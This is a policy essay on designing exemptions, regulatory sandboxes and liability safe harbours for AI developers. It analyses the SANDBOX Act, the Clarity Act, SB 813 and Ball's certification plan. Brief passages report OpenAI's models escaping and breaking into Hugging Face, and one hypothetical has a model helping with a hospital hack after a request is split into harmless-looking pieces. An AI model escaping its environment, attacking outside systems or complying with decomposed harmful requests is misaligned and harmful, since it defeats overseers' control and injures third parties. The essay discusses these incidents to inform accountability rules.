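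The early results were much less impressive. The Pesticide Action Network, which campaigned against the exemptions, says that American methyl bromide use had fallen to 30% of its 1991 level by 2002, and objected in *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* that the exemptions would raise it to 37% in 2005. American companies also held nearly 13,000 tonnes in stock in 2004, so the approved amounts don't show exactly how much farmers used. Even the yearly review could become routine, as when Canada received the same 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2020.

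The treaty never required such nominations for methyl bromide used in quarantine, for example to kill pests in traded goods before they cross a border. That exemption covers a whole category and has outlasted the critical uses. TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) still has a chapter on quarantine and pre-shipment uses and possible replacements. The contrast suggests that requiring nominations may help limit exemptions, but a treatment that keeps out foreign insects may also be harder for a country to replace than one that prepares a strawberry field.

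### The exemptions nobody writes about

These cases are a poor sample of exemptions in general, because people rarely write about an exemption that three companies used for a year before it lapsed. Suppose a country has 1,000 exemptions, of which 50 spread badly. Journalists and scholars write about 40 of those 50 and about ten of the 950 that caused no trouble. Someone who read all 50 accounts would conclude that 80% of exemptions spread, when the true figure is 5%. The two cases that stayed limited are also atypical, since one produced a famous court opinion and the other belongs to an unusually successful treaty.

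Coglianese and colleagues searched federal laws and regulations and found about one word that relieves someone of a duty for every five or six that impose one. Exemptions are evidently an ordinary part of American law, so most of them probably aren't disasters. But counting words can't show how many companies use an exemption or whether it has grown.

Sunset clauses have received somewhat more attention, but Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found few empirical studies of how they work in practice. Underhill and Ayres (2022) have since added an empirical test. Most of this research concerns temporary laws in general. An expiring exemption may behave quite differently from an expiring tax or police power, because the companies that benefit from it will be there to ask for more time.

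Isolating the effect of the burden of proof is harder still. The European Union and the United States faced the same burden for methyl bromide, yet the EU's approved amount fell from 4,393 tonnes in 2005 to zero in 2009, while American exemptions continued through 2016. Something else must explain the difference, perhaps crops, climate or politics. The 2018 change in the rules on digital locks looks more like an experiment, because it made renewal easier while most of the law stayed the same. But the list of exemptions was already growing under the stricter procedure, and manufacturers were adding locks throughout.

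## What should a claim for an exemption have to specify?

A burden of proof has little effect if claimants can meet it with vague claims. Nearly every safety rule slows somebody down, so a claimant who only has to show that a rule "holds back innovation" will usually succeed. A legislature can prevent this by listing the details every claim must include and letting officials reject any claim that omits one. This would be a burden of production, so officials could still deny a complete claim. An official can reject an incomplete claim in an hour, which helps an agency that has no time to write long refusals.

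### Eight particulars

| What the claim must state | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Which duty the claimant wants lifted | A complaint about one rule wins relief from many |
| Which system and which use | An exemption that suits one case spreads to others, as it did from coal seams to shale |
| For how long | A two-year exclusion lasts 46 years |
| What harm the duty causes | Ordinary expense passes for hardship |
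| What risk its removal adds | Officials see only the benefits |
| What safeguard replaces it | The public loses protection that a cheaper measure could have kept |
| What evidence supports the claim | The most confident claimant wins |
| What would end the exemption early | After bad news, the authority has to build a new case to withdraw it |

Countries that wanted to keep using methyl bromide and people who want to break digital locks have had to supply much of this information. The companies that emailed EPA in 2025 to ask for exemptions had to name a plant, a standard and a period, but they did not have to say what would protect the plant's neighbours during that period.

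The claimant should specify the harm that complying with the particular requirement would cause, compared with not complying, for the system and period the exemption would cover. It should normally estimate the added risk over the same period, or it may compare ten years of benefits with eight weeks of risk. An open-weight release needs a longer risk estimate because the risk continues after the exemption ends.

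The event that ends an exemption should be something an outsider can observe. For example, "if the model contacts any computer outside the test network" is a much better condition than "if the model proves unsafe", which requires somebody to prove that the model is unsafe.

### Two invented claims

The claim "Testing rules will let China win" contains none of the eight particulars. It doesn't specify which rules, whose models or what China would win, and no fact about any one test could disprove it.

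The rewritten claim starts with the duty from which the developer wants an exemption. A delay to public release alone would hardly affect a national lead, so this example assumes that the law also bars internal use until the tests end, and that the claimant is the country's leading developer. The developer can then request a specific exemption. The table compares its rewritten claim with one from another developer that wants to shorten a single test because a government institute abroad has already run an equivalent test.

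| Particular | "China will win", rewritten | Equivalent test |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Ban on internal use during testing | Two-week cyberattack test, cut to three days |
| System and use | Model A, for 200 researchers on the company's own servers | Model B, for public release |
| Period | Eight weeks | This release only |
| Harm from the duty | Two weeks of research lost, out of an estimated ten-week lead | Eleven days' delay to repeat known results |
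| Added risk | An untested model escapes from the company's network | The earlier test missed something |
| Safeguard | No internet access, and an outside evaluator who can stop the work | Rerun of 30 tasks chosen at random from 200 |
| Evidence | Research output with and without the model in a short supervised trial; the government's estimate of the lead | Both task lists, the earlier results, and proof that the model is the same |
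| Early end | Any attempt to leave the network, or a new estimate that puts the lead above six months | Any rerun that gives a materially different result |

The two lost weeks come from the developer's estimate that its researchers get 25% more done with Model A, so eight weeks with it are worth ten without. A regulator can check the 25% figure against the trial and ask the government about the lead, which the developer has no good way of knowing. The regulator might still refuse the exemption, because two weeks may matter little and an escape could do great damage. But the rewritten claim can be shown to be false, and it no longer includes any argument for selling the product early.

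The request about Model B is easier to judge. If the earlier results were wrong for 20 of the 200 tasks, rerunning 30 tasks would expose at least one error about 97% of the time. If they were wrong for only four, the chance falls to about 48%. Rerunning only 30 tasks is therefore reasonable if the danger would show up across many tasks, but a poor idea if it might show up in only one.

### The SANDBOX Act, step by step

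Senator Ted Cruz's *SANDBOX Act*, introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for waivers from federal rules, in order to test AI products or offer them to consumers. The office's director would run the programme. The bill covers agency rules and guidance, including rules that a statute requires agencies to issue. No federal rule currently makes developers test frontier models, but if an agency issued one, companies could apply to have it waived.

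In its application, a company has to describe its product, name each rule it wants waived and say why, and state how long it wants the waiver to last. It must also list the foreseeable risks, say how it would reduce them, and explain why the benefits outweigh them. These requirements cover most of the eight particulars. But the company need not submit evidence or name an event that would end the waiver early, and the benefits it describes can be purely private, such as making its own business more efficient.

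The definition of risk is also narrow for a law about AI. A "health and safety risk" is one "likely to cause" death, injury or a substantial effect on health. Read literally, this definition excludes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe.

Once the company has applied, much of the burden moves to the government.

| Step | Who must show what | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Company: why it needs each waiver and why the benefits outweigh the risks | The application is incomplete |
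| Agency review (90 days, plus one 30-day extension) | Agency: whether it approves or refuses | The director presumes that it has no objection |
| Refusal | Agency: how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that is, and why a partial or amended waiver would not work | The company has grounds to challenge the refusal |
| Appeal (60 days) | Company: an answer to the agency's concerns | The refusal stands |
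| Renewal (every two years) | Director: a material change, or a breach the company cannot correct | The director must renew |
| Revocation | Director: a breach still uncorrected after at least 30 days | The waiver continues |

Public Citizen says that applicants would automatically receive a waiver if an agency did not respond. The bill does not go quite that far, because the director "may proceed" and could presumably still decline. But the programme's stated purpose is to encourage AI development, so its director would have little reason to carry out the review that the agency had not done.

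Requiring reasons for a refusal is sensible, but the bill sets a higher standard for the agency than for the company. The agency must address how likely each harm is, while the company only has to describe the risks. An approval takes less explaining than a refusal, so an overworked official has a reason to approve.

On appeal, the director decides whether the company has "sufficiently" answered the agency, and can overrule the agency. The director can also apply for waivers. If an agency refuses the director's application, the director must write a statement answering the agency's concerns and then, as the bill reads, judge whether that statement is good enough.

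Under Cruz's bill, a waiver lasts two years and the company can renew it four times, for a total of ten years. A letter published by the Writers Guild of America objects that no pilot project needs that long. Outsiders can contest the renewal of a digital-lock exemption, but under the bill only the director can find that circumstances have changed, and the director would rely largely on the company's own reports. Unexpected harm is not in itself a ground for revoking a waiver, so a company that follows its written agreement could keep its waiver after an accident unless the agreement provides otherwise.

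The last step could make a temporary waiver permanent for everyone. Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, and Congress would vote under a fast procedure that limits House debate to two hours. The director would have to explain why both the rules that companies had operated without and the rules that agencies had refused to waive should change, so a rule that an agency had successfully defended against a waiver would still appear on the list.

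### Supporters, critics and the bill's prospects

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework* presents the bill as giving developers space to launch products without "outdated or inflexible" rules, as part of a plan to win the AI race against China. Some federal rules are surely outdated, and a waiver is a reasonable way to find out which. But the argument about China is much like the original version of the claim in the invented example, and Cruz's own application form would require more detail than that argument provides.

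Critics on the left and the free-market right make a similar objection. Goodwin's *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* argues that exempting businesses one at a time invites officials to hand out political favours. Nabil's *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes* (2025), written for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, warns that admitted firms would gain an advantage over competitors that still had to obey the rules. It adds that the White House office lacks the expertise of bodies such as the FDA, and that the bill sets no clear criteria for choosing participants. (It gives the longest waiver as twelve years, but that is the length of the programme.) The Revolving Door Project points out that one application could apparently list any number of rules. The company would still have to give a reason for each.

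Public Citizen fears that the annual list of rules to repeal would press Congress to remove safeguards for good, while Nabil thinks the procedure is too slow and political to turn what agencies learn into better rules. Nabil seems right about small corrections, which an agency could make itself. But Public Citizen's fear seems justified for a rule that protects against rare disasters, because if a few companies operated safely without it for years, that would be little evidence that it is unnecessary.

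Cruz chairs the committee that has the bill, and *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) suggests he may be the Senate's most influential member on AI. But PolicySoup's legislative tracker page, *SANDBOX Act*, showed no committee activity by June 2026. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Opponents still took it seriously in September, when the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) called it an unprecedented mechanism for deregulation.

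### An AI sandbox in a cryptocurrency bill

A second attempt came in July 2026, in a bill about digital assets. Section 10509 of the U.S. Senate's *Clarity Act* would require six federal financial regulators, including the Federal Reserve, to set up "AI Innovation Labs". A bank, for example, could ask its regulator to waive or modify a rule for an AI project.

In several ways, the section follows the list of particulars more closely than Cruz's bill does. The bank must propose another way of meeting the rule's requirements, an end date, and limits on the project's size and growth. It must explain why the alternative is essential to its operations and why the project would not endanger the financial system. The regulator must approve if the applicant "shows that it is more likely than not" that the application meets these standards, so the applicant bears the burden of persuasion at the ordinary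 standard. A regulator can also go to court to stop a project that puts consumers in immediate danger.

Approval by default undoes some of this. A regulator has 120 days to decide and can extend that by another 120. If it still has not decided, the application "will automatically be deemed approved". An applicant with a weak case could therefore win approval after eight months without showing anything. The end date is also less strict than it looks, because regulators would have to let each project run for at least a year and provide a way to extend it, and the section sets no maximum.

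Woodall (2026), in *Sandbox or Quicksand*, a critique for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, calls this "presumptive approval". The term is an overstatement when a regulator reads the application, since the applicant has to make its case first. Woodall's criticism of what the applicant has to show is more convincing. The standards consist largely of explanations that the application must contain, so a regulator might have to approve a doubtful project because its application is well written. Woodall also objects that banks would not have to tell customers about the AI or let them opt out. Americans for Financial Reform's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026) is a letter from 78 organisations asking Senate leaders to oppose the section.

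A House committee passed a similar bill in June, according to Woodall. The Senate version has stalled along with the rest of the cryptocurrency bill, for reasons that had little to do with AI. CBS News reported the defeat in September (*Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026), and EconoTimes gives the procedural vote as 49 to 50 (*Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026). The bill will lapse on 3 January (Daodu, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*, 2026).

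### Sandboxes in Europe, Utah and Texas

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to create or join at least one AI sandbox, but a company in one gets supervision and advice rather than a waiver of the Act's duties. If the company follows the agreed plan and officials' guidance in good faith, officials will not fine it for breaching the Act, but it remains liable for any damage. Because this is less than a waiver, the company needs to justify less. Spain, which started early, admitted 12 high-risk systems to a pilot in 2025 and drew on it to write guides for other companies, which are useful even if none of the 12 products succeeds.

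Utah and Texas both offer companies relief from state rules. Utah's 2024 law requires a company to show that it has the skill and money to run its test responsibly, that the benefits may outweigh the risks, and that it has limited the test's scale and length to suit those risks. Agreements last up to a year and can be extended once for another year. A Texas law in force since January 2026 allows up to three years, or longer for good cause. Applicants there must assess the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety and plan for harm, and participants must report every three months. Participants must also obey the same law's bans on certain uses of AI, such as systems meant to encourage suicide. Making some duties impossible to waive is a simple protection that Cruz's bill lacks.

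In October 2025 Nabil wrote that it was not yet clear whether the states' AI sandboxes would attract companies or lead to better rules. Older sandboxes give some idea of what to expect.

| Sandbox | Participants |
|---|---|
| Hong Kong, financial technology | Over 200 by late 2021 |
| United Kingdom, financial technology | Over 100 by late 2021 |
| Utah, legal services | 31 within a year of opening in 2020 |
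| Hawaii, digital currency | 16 by November 2021 |
| Arizona, financial technology | 11 by November 2021 |
| Several other US states, financial technology | None by late 2021 |

Nabil credits the success of Utah's legal sandbox to clear eligibility rules and officials who stayed involved. The value of the relief must matter too, since a state waiver does little for a company that still has to obey federal law. But the number of participants shows only that companies wanted to join. Judging whether a sandbox worked requires knowing how many of its products harmed someone and how many rules changed because of it. Few programmes have reported either in a form that allows comparison.

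### Small firms, secrets and unforeseen uses

Requiring a long list of details favours companies with large legal departments. Cruz's bill would sensibly let officials help applicants fill in a standard form, but accepting an unsupported statement goes too far. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) objected that part of the cryptocurrency bill would let firms seek exemptions "merely by averring that they are small businesses" with an innovative technology.

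Firms that need the same exemption can also submit a joint claim. If a thorough claim costs $200,000 to prepare and 40 start-ups share it, each pays $5,000. The authority could then exempt a defined class, such as models that differ from a tested model only in the language of their replies. The weakness of a class exemption is that officials no longer examine each system, so an outsider must be able to check that the conditions are met, and each firm using the exemption should at least have to register.

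Under Cruz's bill, when the director wins a waiver on the office's own application, the office publishes it. Any company can then apply to use the waiver by signing a written agreement and meeting any requirements the director sets. This could help small firms considerably. The process would be safer if someone other than the director decided the appeal.

Publishing a full claim could expose secrets, particularly when it describes how a model might help with a cyberattack. But if companies must leave out confidential information, they may also leave out their best evidence, a risk that EPA's instructions created in 2025. It would be better for companies to file the full claim in confidence and publish a summary that names the company, the duty, the period, the replacement safeguard and the events that would end the exemption. An independent evaluator could examine the rest. The cryptocurrency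 bill would hide too much, because its public reports could not name participants. Cruz's bill would protect trade secrets but require companies to tell consumers that they hold a waiver, and the director would name them in an annual report to Congress.

The hardest objection is that nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. In *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*, the law firm Steptoe sees waivers as most valuable for novel applications, and those have the least evidence behind them. A claimant can deal with this by specifying limits instead of uses. It might ask to serve 1,000 adults for three months with a model that cannot run code or spend money. Users could then try things that neither the developer nor the regulator had thought of, and the developer would need to file a new claim only to go beyond those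 limits.

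## How should a safe harbour be designed?

A safe harbour, unlike a waiver, is a standing offer to every developer that meets the stated conditions. The developer gets certainty, which it may value more than a lighter duty because it can budget for a known test but not for an unpredictable jury. In return, it is supposed to take more care to protect the public than it otherwise would. The trade is bad if developers would have met the conditions anyway, or if the conditions have little to do with the harm.

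### Four kinds of protection

Protection from penalties is the least troubling kind of safe harbour, because the state gives up only its own claim. The Texas law that created an AI sandbox includes such a defence. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law's bans on certain uses of AI. A company is not liable if it discovered its own violation, either through testing or through an internal review while it substantially followed a recognised risk framework, such as the one published by NIST, the federal standards agency. Following a framework is not enough without finding the problem, although people often describe the defence that way. Requiring the company to find the problem is a good condition, because it rewards companies for looking. The company would probably have to prove that it met the condition, under the ordinary rule for exceptions.

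Protection from liability to victims is different because the state gives up the victims' claims rather than its own. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would stop people from suing a developer over an AI product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a description of the model, the instructions that govern its behaviour and its known weaknesses, and keep them up to date. It would lose the protection if it had been reckless or dishonest. The client could still sue the professional, which is fair if the professional could have caught the error. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse on 3 January 2027. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would instead make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

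A presumption of compliance makes it easier for a developer to show that it obeyed the law. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models is a weak version. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Signatories still have to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, but they can rely on the code to do so. The Act reserves a formal presumption for technical standards that will come later. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's. Kodama and Chen quote official guidelines under which companies in Meta's position may also receive more requests for information.

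The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and signing the code does not excuse a company that breaks them. OpenAI had signed it when it failed to file a required report about its models' escape in May. The code also exempts signatories from bringing in outside evaluators for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. This small exemption would suit the developer in the eight-week example.

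Outside researchers need protection from developers. A company's terms of service may forbid attacks on its models, so a researcher who tests the safeguards risks a lawsuit or a closed account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting good-faith researchers and auditors from both, which would cover risks that copyright exemptions leave in place. Researchers would have to disclose flaws responsibly and not misuse sensitive data, and in a dispute they would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers could promise most of this protection now, without waiting for a law.

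### Certification by private bodies

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out a plan for protecting developers from victims' claims. A government commission would license private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body would write its own safety standards, certify developers that chose to join, and audit them every year. A certified developer would be protected from all tort claims (civil claims for injury or damage) over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover harm a model caused while the developer itself was using it, so OpenAI would have had none for the break-in at Hugging Face.

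Ball argues that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and nobody can sue the phone company because a fraudster used a phone. Courts ask whether a harm was foreseeable, but almost anything people do with intelligence is foreseeable. Lawyers would also pursue the richest company rather than the one most at fault. One bad ruling could set the American industry back by months in its competition with China.

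The telephone comparison is only partly convincing. An AI developer can train a model to refuse to help a fraudster and can measure how often it refuses, which a phone company can't do with its lines. Ball also points out that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort suits, against an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But that programme pays victims from a fund, and Ball proposes no fund to replace the lawsuits he would end. Victims could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person might be anonymous or unable to pay.

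*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) instead suggests capping the liability of AI developers that earn a federal safety certificate, much as American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it. Victims would receive some compensation under a cap, though possibly much less than they had lost. Nuclear operators also remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operators' security was inadequate, which is close to the reverse of Ball's rule on misuse.

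Under Ball's plan, developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball wants private certifiers to compete because competition should lower costs and produce better methods of oversight. As a safeguard, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers with careless clients.

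Whether that is enough depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $10 million a year in safety work, and losing protection would cost it $300 million. On average, the developer saves money by using the lenient certifier unless the yearly chance of revocation is above about 3.3%. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a large certifier's licence. If four of the five largest developers had the same certifier, revocation would expose all four to lawsuits at once, including any that had done nothing wrong. A lenient certifier could therefore become less likely to lose its licence as it gained clients.

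Smaller sanctions would be easier to use. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could fine an auditor or withdraw its accreditation, and standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a friendly one. They propose no shield for audited developers. In a footnote, they warn that a broad shield in return for shallow audits would make almost everyone worse off, and say the case for one is strongest where best practice could not plausibly have prevented a user's deliberate misuse. (Ball is one of the paper's many co-authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it.)

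Ball suggests softening his proposal by ending full protection above a ceiling, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, the developer would have either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Developers would then still face the threat of lawsuits over the largest disasters. But the victims of a $400 million fraud would get nothing from the developer, while those of a $600 million fraud could sue. Somebody would also have to decide whether a thousand thefts of $1 million each count as one incident. Ball acknowledges that damage is hard to estimate without a lawsuit, and says the law would have to name a neutral party to estimate it.

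The rebuttable presumption could instead replace full protection for every claim. Ball expects some developers would then decline to join. That is a drawback in a voluntary scheme, although a developer that will join only if it gets complete immunity may expect to need that immunity.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

California considered a liability shield even more generous than the one in Ball's plan, but ended up with none. The first full version of SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers. If a model was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the defendant would have had a complete defence except against claims of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and Ball was a fellow there.

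*SB 813* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in the certified AI that drives its cars but sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee also feared that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for business. Consumer lawyers opposed the bill, as did the California Chamber of Commerce, which complained of vague terms such as "heightened care".

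In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. An injured person could overcome it by introducing admissible evidence to the contrary. Such a presumption adds very little to the injured person's burden, because anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless.

McNerney removed the presumption when he rewrote the bill in January 2026, as the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. A later version would have created a state commission to write safety standards, but legislators removed that provision in August. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the removal but called the rest of the bill premature.

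Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which developers don't have to hire. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit done to the proper standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can therefore show the jury a favourable audit, and a victim can presumably show an unfavourable one. Consumer lawyers had argued that courts could already consider good standards without giving anyone immunity.

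| Example | Protection | What the protected party must show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Easier proof of compliance | That it follows the code | In use; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Texas defence | No state penalty | That it found its own violation by an approved route | In force since January 2026 |
| RISE Act | No claims over errors in professional use | That it published and updated the required documents | Not passed; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
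| Ball's proposal | No tort claims over users' misuse | That a licensed body certified it | Proposal only |
| SB 813, March 2025 | No claims for injury or property damage | That the model had a certificate at the time | Abandoned |
| SB 813, final text | None, but an audit counts as evidence | Nothing | Signed September 2026; criteria due by 2028 |
| Researchers' safe harbour | No lawsuits or closed accounts | That they tested and disclosed responsibly | Proposal only |

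### Seven choices and where each puts the burden

Lawmakers must first choose the entry conditions, which can cover what a developer does, such as publishing a document, or how its model behaves, such as refusing 99% of a set of dangerous requests. A developer's conduct is easier to prove but less closely tied to safety than its model's behaviour. Tests of behaviour are still unreliable, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. A sensible law would probably make the developer prove that it meets both kinds of condition. It should also require more than existing law does. Large developers in California must already publish a safety framework and follow it, so a safe harbour with only those conditions would not require them to do anything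 new.

A safe harbour's design must also settle who certifies that developers have met its conditions. If developers certify themselves, as under the RISE Act, they don't have to prove that they met the conditions until somebody sues, perhaps years later. An outside certifier makes them prove it in advance. But outside scrutiny is expensive, and the company being examined often pays for it. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, used $400,000 worth of AI processing to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paid for the credits. SB 813 lets verifiers accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. Even so, a verifier has a reason to please a company that might hire it again.

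A safe harbour should cover the same harms that the certifier examined. If a certifier tested only whether a model helps with cyberattacks, the certificate should not protect the developer when the model encourages a teenager's suicide. Ball accepts this principle for discrimination, since he would offer protection there only if certifiers also had to deal with bias. The developer should have to show that the harm falls within the certificate's scope, because the developer chose what to have tested.

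If the protection is a presumption, the law must state who can rebut it and how strong the evidence must be. Victims, and not only the regulator, need the right to rebut it, because careless developers would otherwise stay protected when the regulator is too understaffed to act. Requiring victims to prove carelessness by clear and convincing evidence falls between a presumption that any contrary evidence can defeat, which barely helps the developer, and an irrebuttable one, which is immunity.

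Victims can't rebut anything without records, so the law needs disclosure duties. A developer should have to tell its certifier about every serious risk it knows of and, because it has the correspondence, prove later that it did so. The certifier can then publish its findings. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic proposed in June that independent evaluators should publish reviews of developers' risk reports and judge whether the redactions were appropriate. A White House body has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a news page run by the software company Emergent. Limiting fines in this way is reasonable, because a company that expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet, but encouraging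 companies to report would be a poor reason to take away a victim's claim.

A developer can lose its protection automatically or only after someone proves misconduct. Under Ball's plan, the victim would have to prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, or the certifier would have to find that the developer had broken its standards. An automatic trigger puts less of the burden on victims and certifiers. For example, if a model escapes its test environment, the certificate could be suspended until the developer shows that it has fixed the cause. A developer that deceived its certifier should lose its protection from the date of the deception. Otherwise the safe harbour would still block claims by the people whose injuries exposed the deception, even though people injured later could sue.

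Finally, the conditions have to keep up with the technology. The Texas defence refers to the most recent version of NIST's framework, so it updates automatically, but this also lets a federal agency change what Texas requires. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's findings lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Like a sunset clause, this would make the developer prove its case again. A stricter standard should not apply to earlier harm. If the standard changes in June, a developer that met the old one in March should keep its protection for harm done in April.

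### One incident under two designs

Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to break into a hospital's computers and shut them down, which costs the hospital $30 million. Three months earlier, the developer's own testers had found that the model would help with such an attack if the user split the request into harmless-looking pieces. This worked in 40 of 100 attempts. The developer did not fix the problem or tell its certifier. The hospital sues for negligence.

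One design gives the developer full immunity on certification. It resembles the first version of SB 813 but lacks that bill's exception for intentional misconduct. The other design presumes that the developer took reasonable care, so a hospital suing the developer must prove carelessness by clear and convincing evidence. If the developer hid a known risk from its certifier, the presumption fails and the ordinary standard of proof applies.

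| Question | Full immunity | Presumption that fails on concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model have a valid certificate? | Developer must prove it | Developer must prove it |
| Did the developer know about the trick? | Irrelevant | Hospital must prove it, using the developer's test records |
| Did the developer tell its certifier? | Irrelevant | Developer must prove it |
| Was the developer careless? | Irrelevant | Hospital must prove it, at the ordinary standard if the developer hid the risk |
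| Did that carelessness cause the loss? | Irrelevant | Hospital must prove it |
| Likely result | Hospital loses at once | Hospital has a good chance |

Under full immunity, the case ends when the developer produces its certificate. The hospital never sees the developer's internal records, so the failed test may never become public. Many lawsuits that Section 230 stops early also end before the plaintiff sees the defendant's records. The certifier could withdraw the certificate if it learned of the failed test, but the hospital would still have to pay for the damage.

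Under the presumption, the hospital needs a court order to get the test records. If they show that the developer knew about the problem, the developer has to produce a message or report telling the certifier. It can't, so the presumption fails, but the hospital still has to persuade the court that a reasonable developer would have fixed the problem, and that the criminal used this trick rather than some other method. Had the developer reported the test and followed the certifier's advice, the presumption would have stood, and the hospital would probably have lost.

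The presumption deters developers from hiding risks only if they are likely to be found out. Suppose a fix would have cost $2 million and prevented a 10% chance of the $30 million loss, so it was worth making. With full immunity, the developer saves $2 million by doing nothing. With the presumption, suppose the hospital has a 50% chance of uncovering the test, wins 80% of the time if it does, and never wins otherwise. The developer's expected liability is then $1.2 million, which is still less than the cost of the fix. If the chance of discovery rises to 90%, the expected liability rises to about $2.2 million, and the fix costs less. A legislature that chooses the presumption should therefore also give victims access to test records, protect employees who reveal hidden results, and fine developers that deceive their certifiers.
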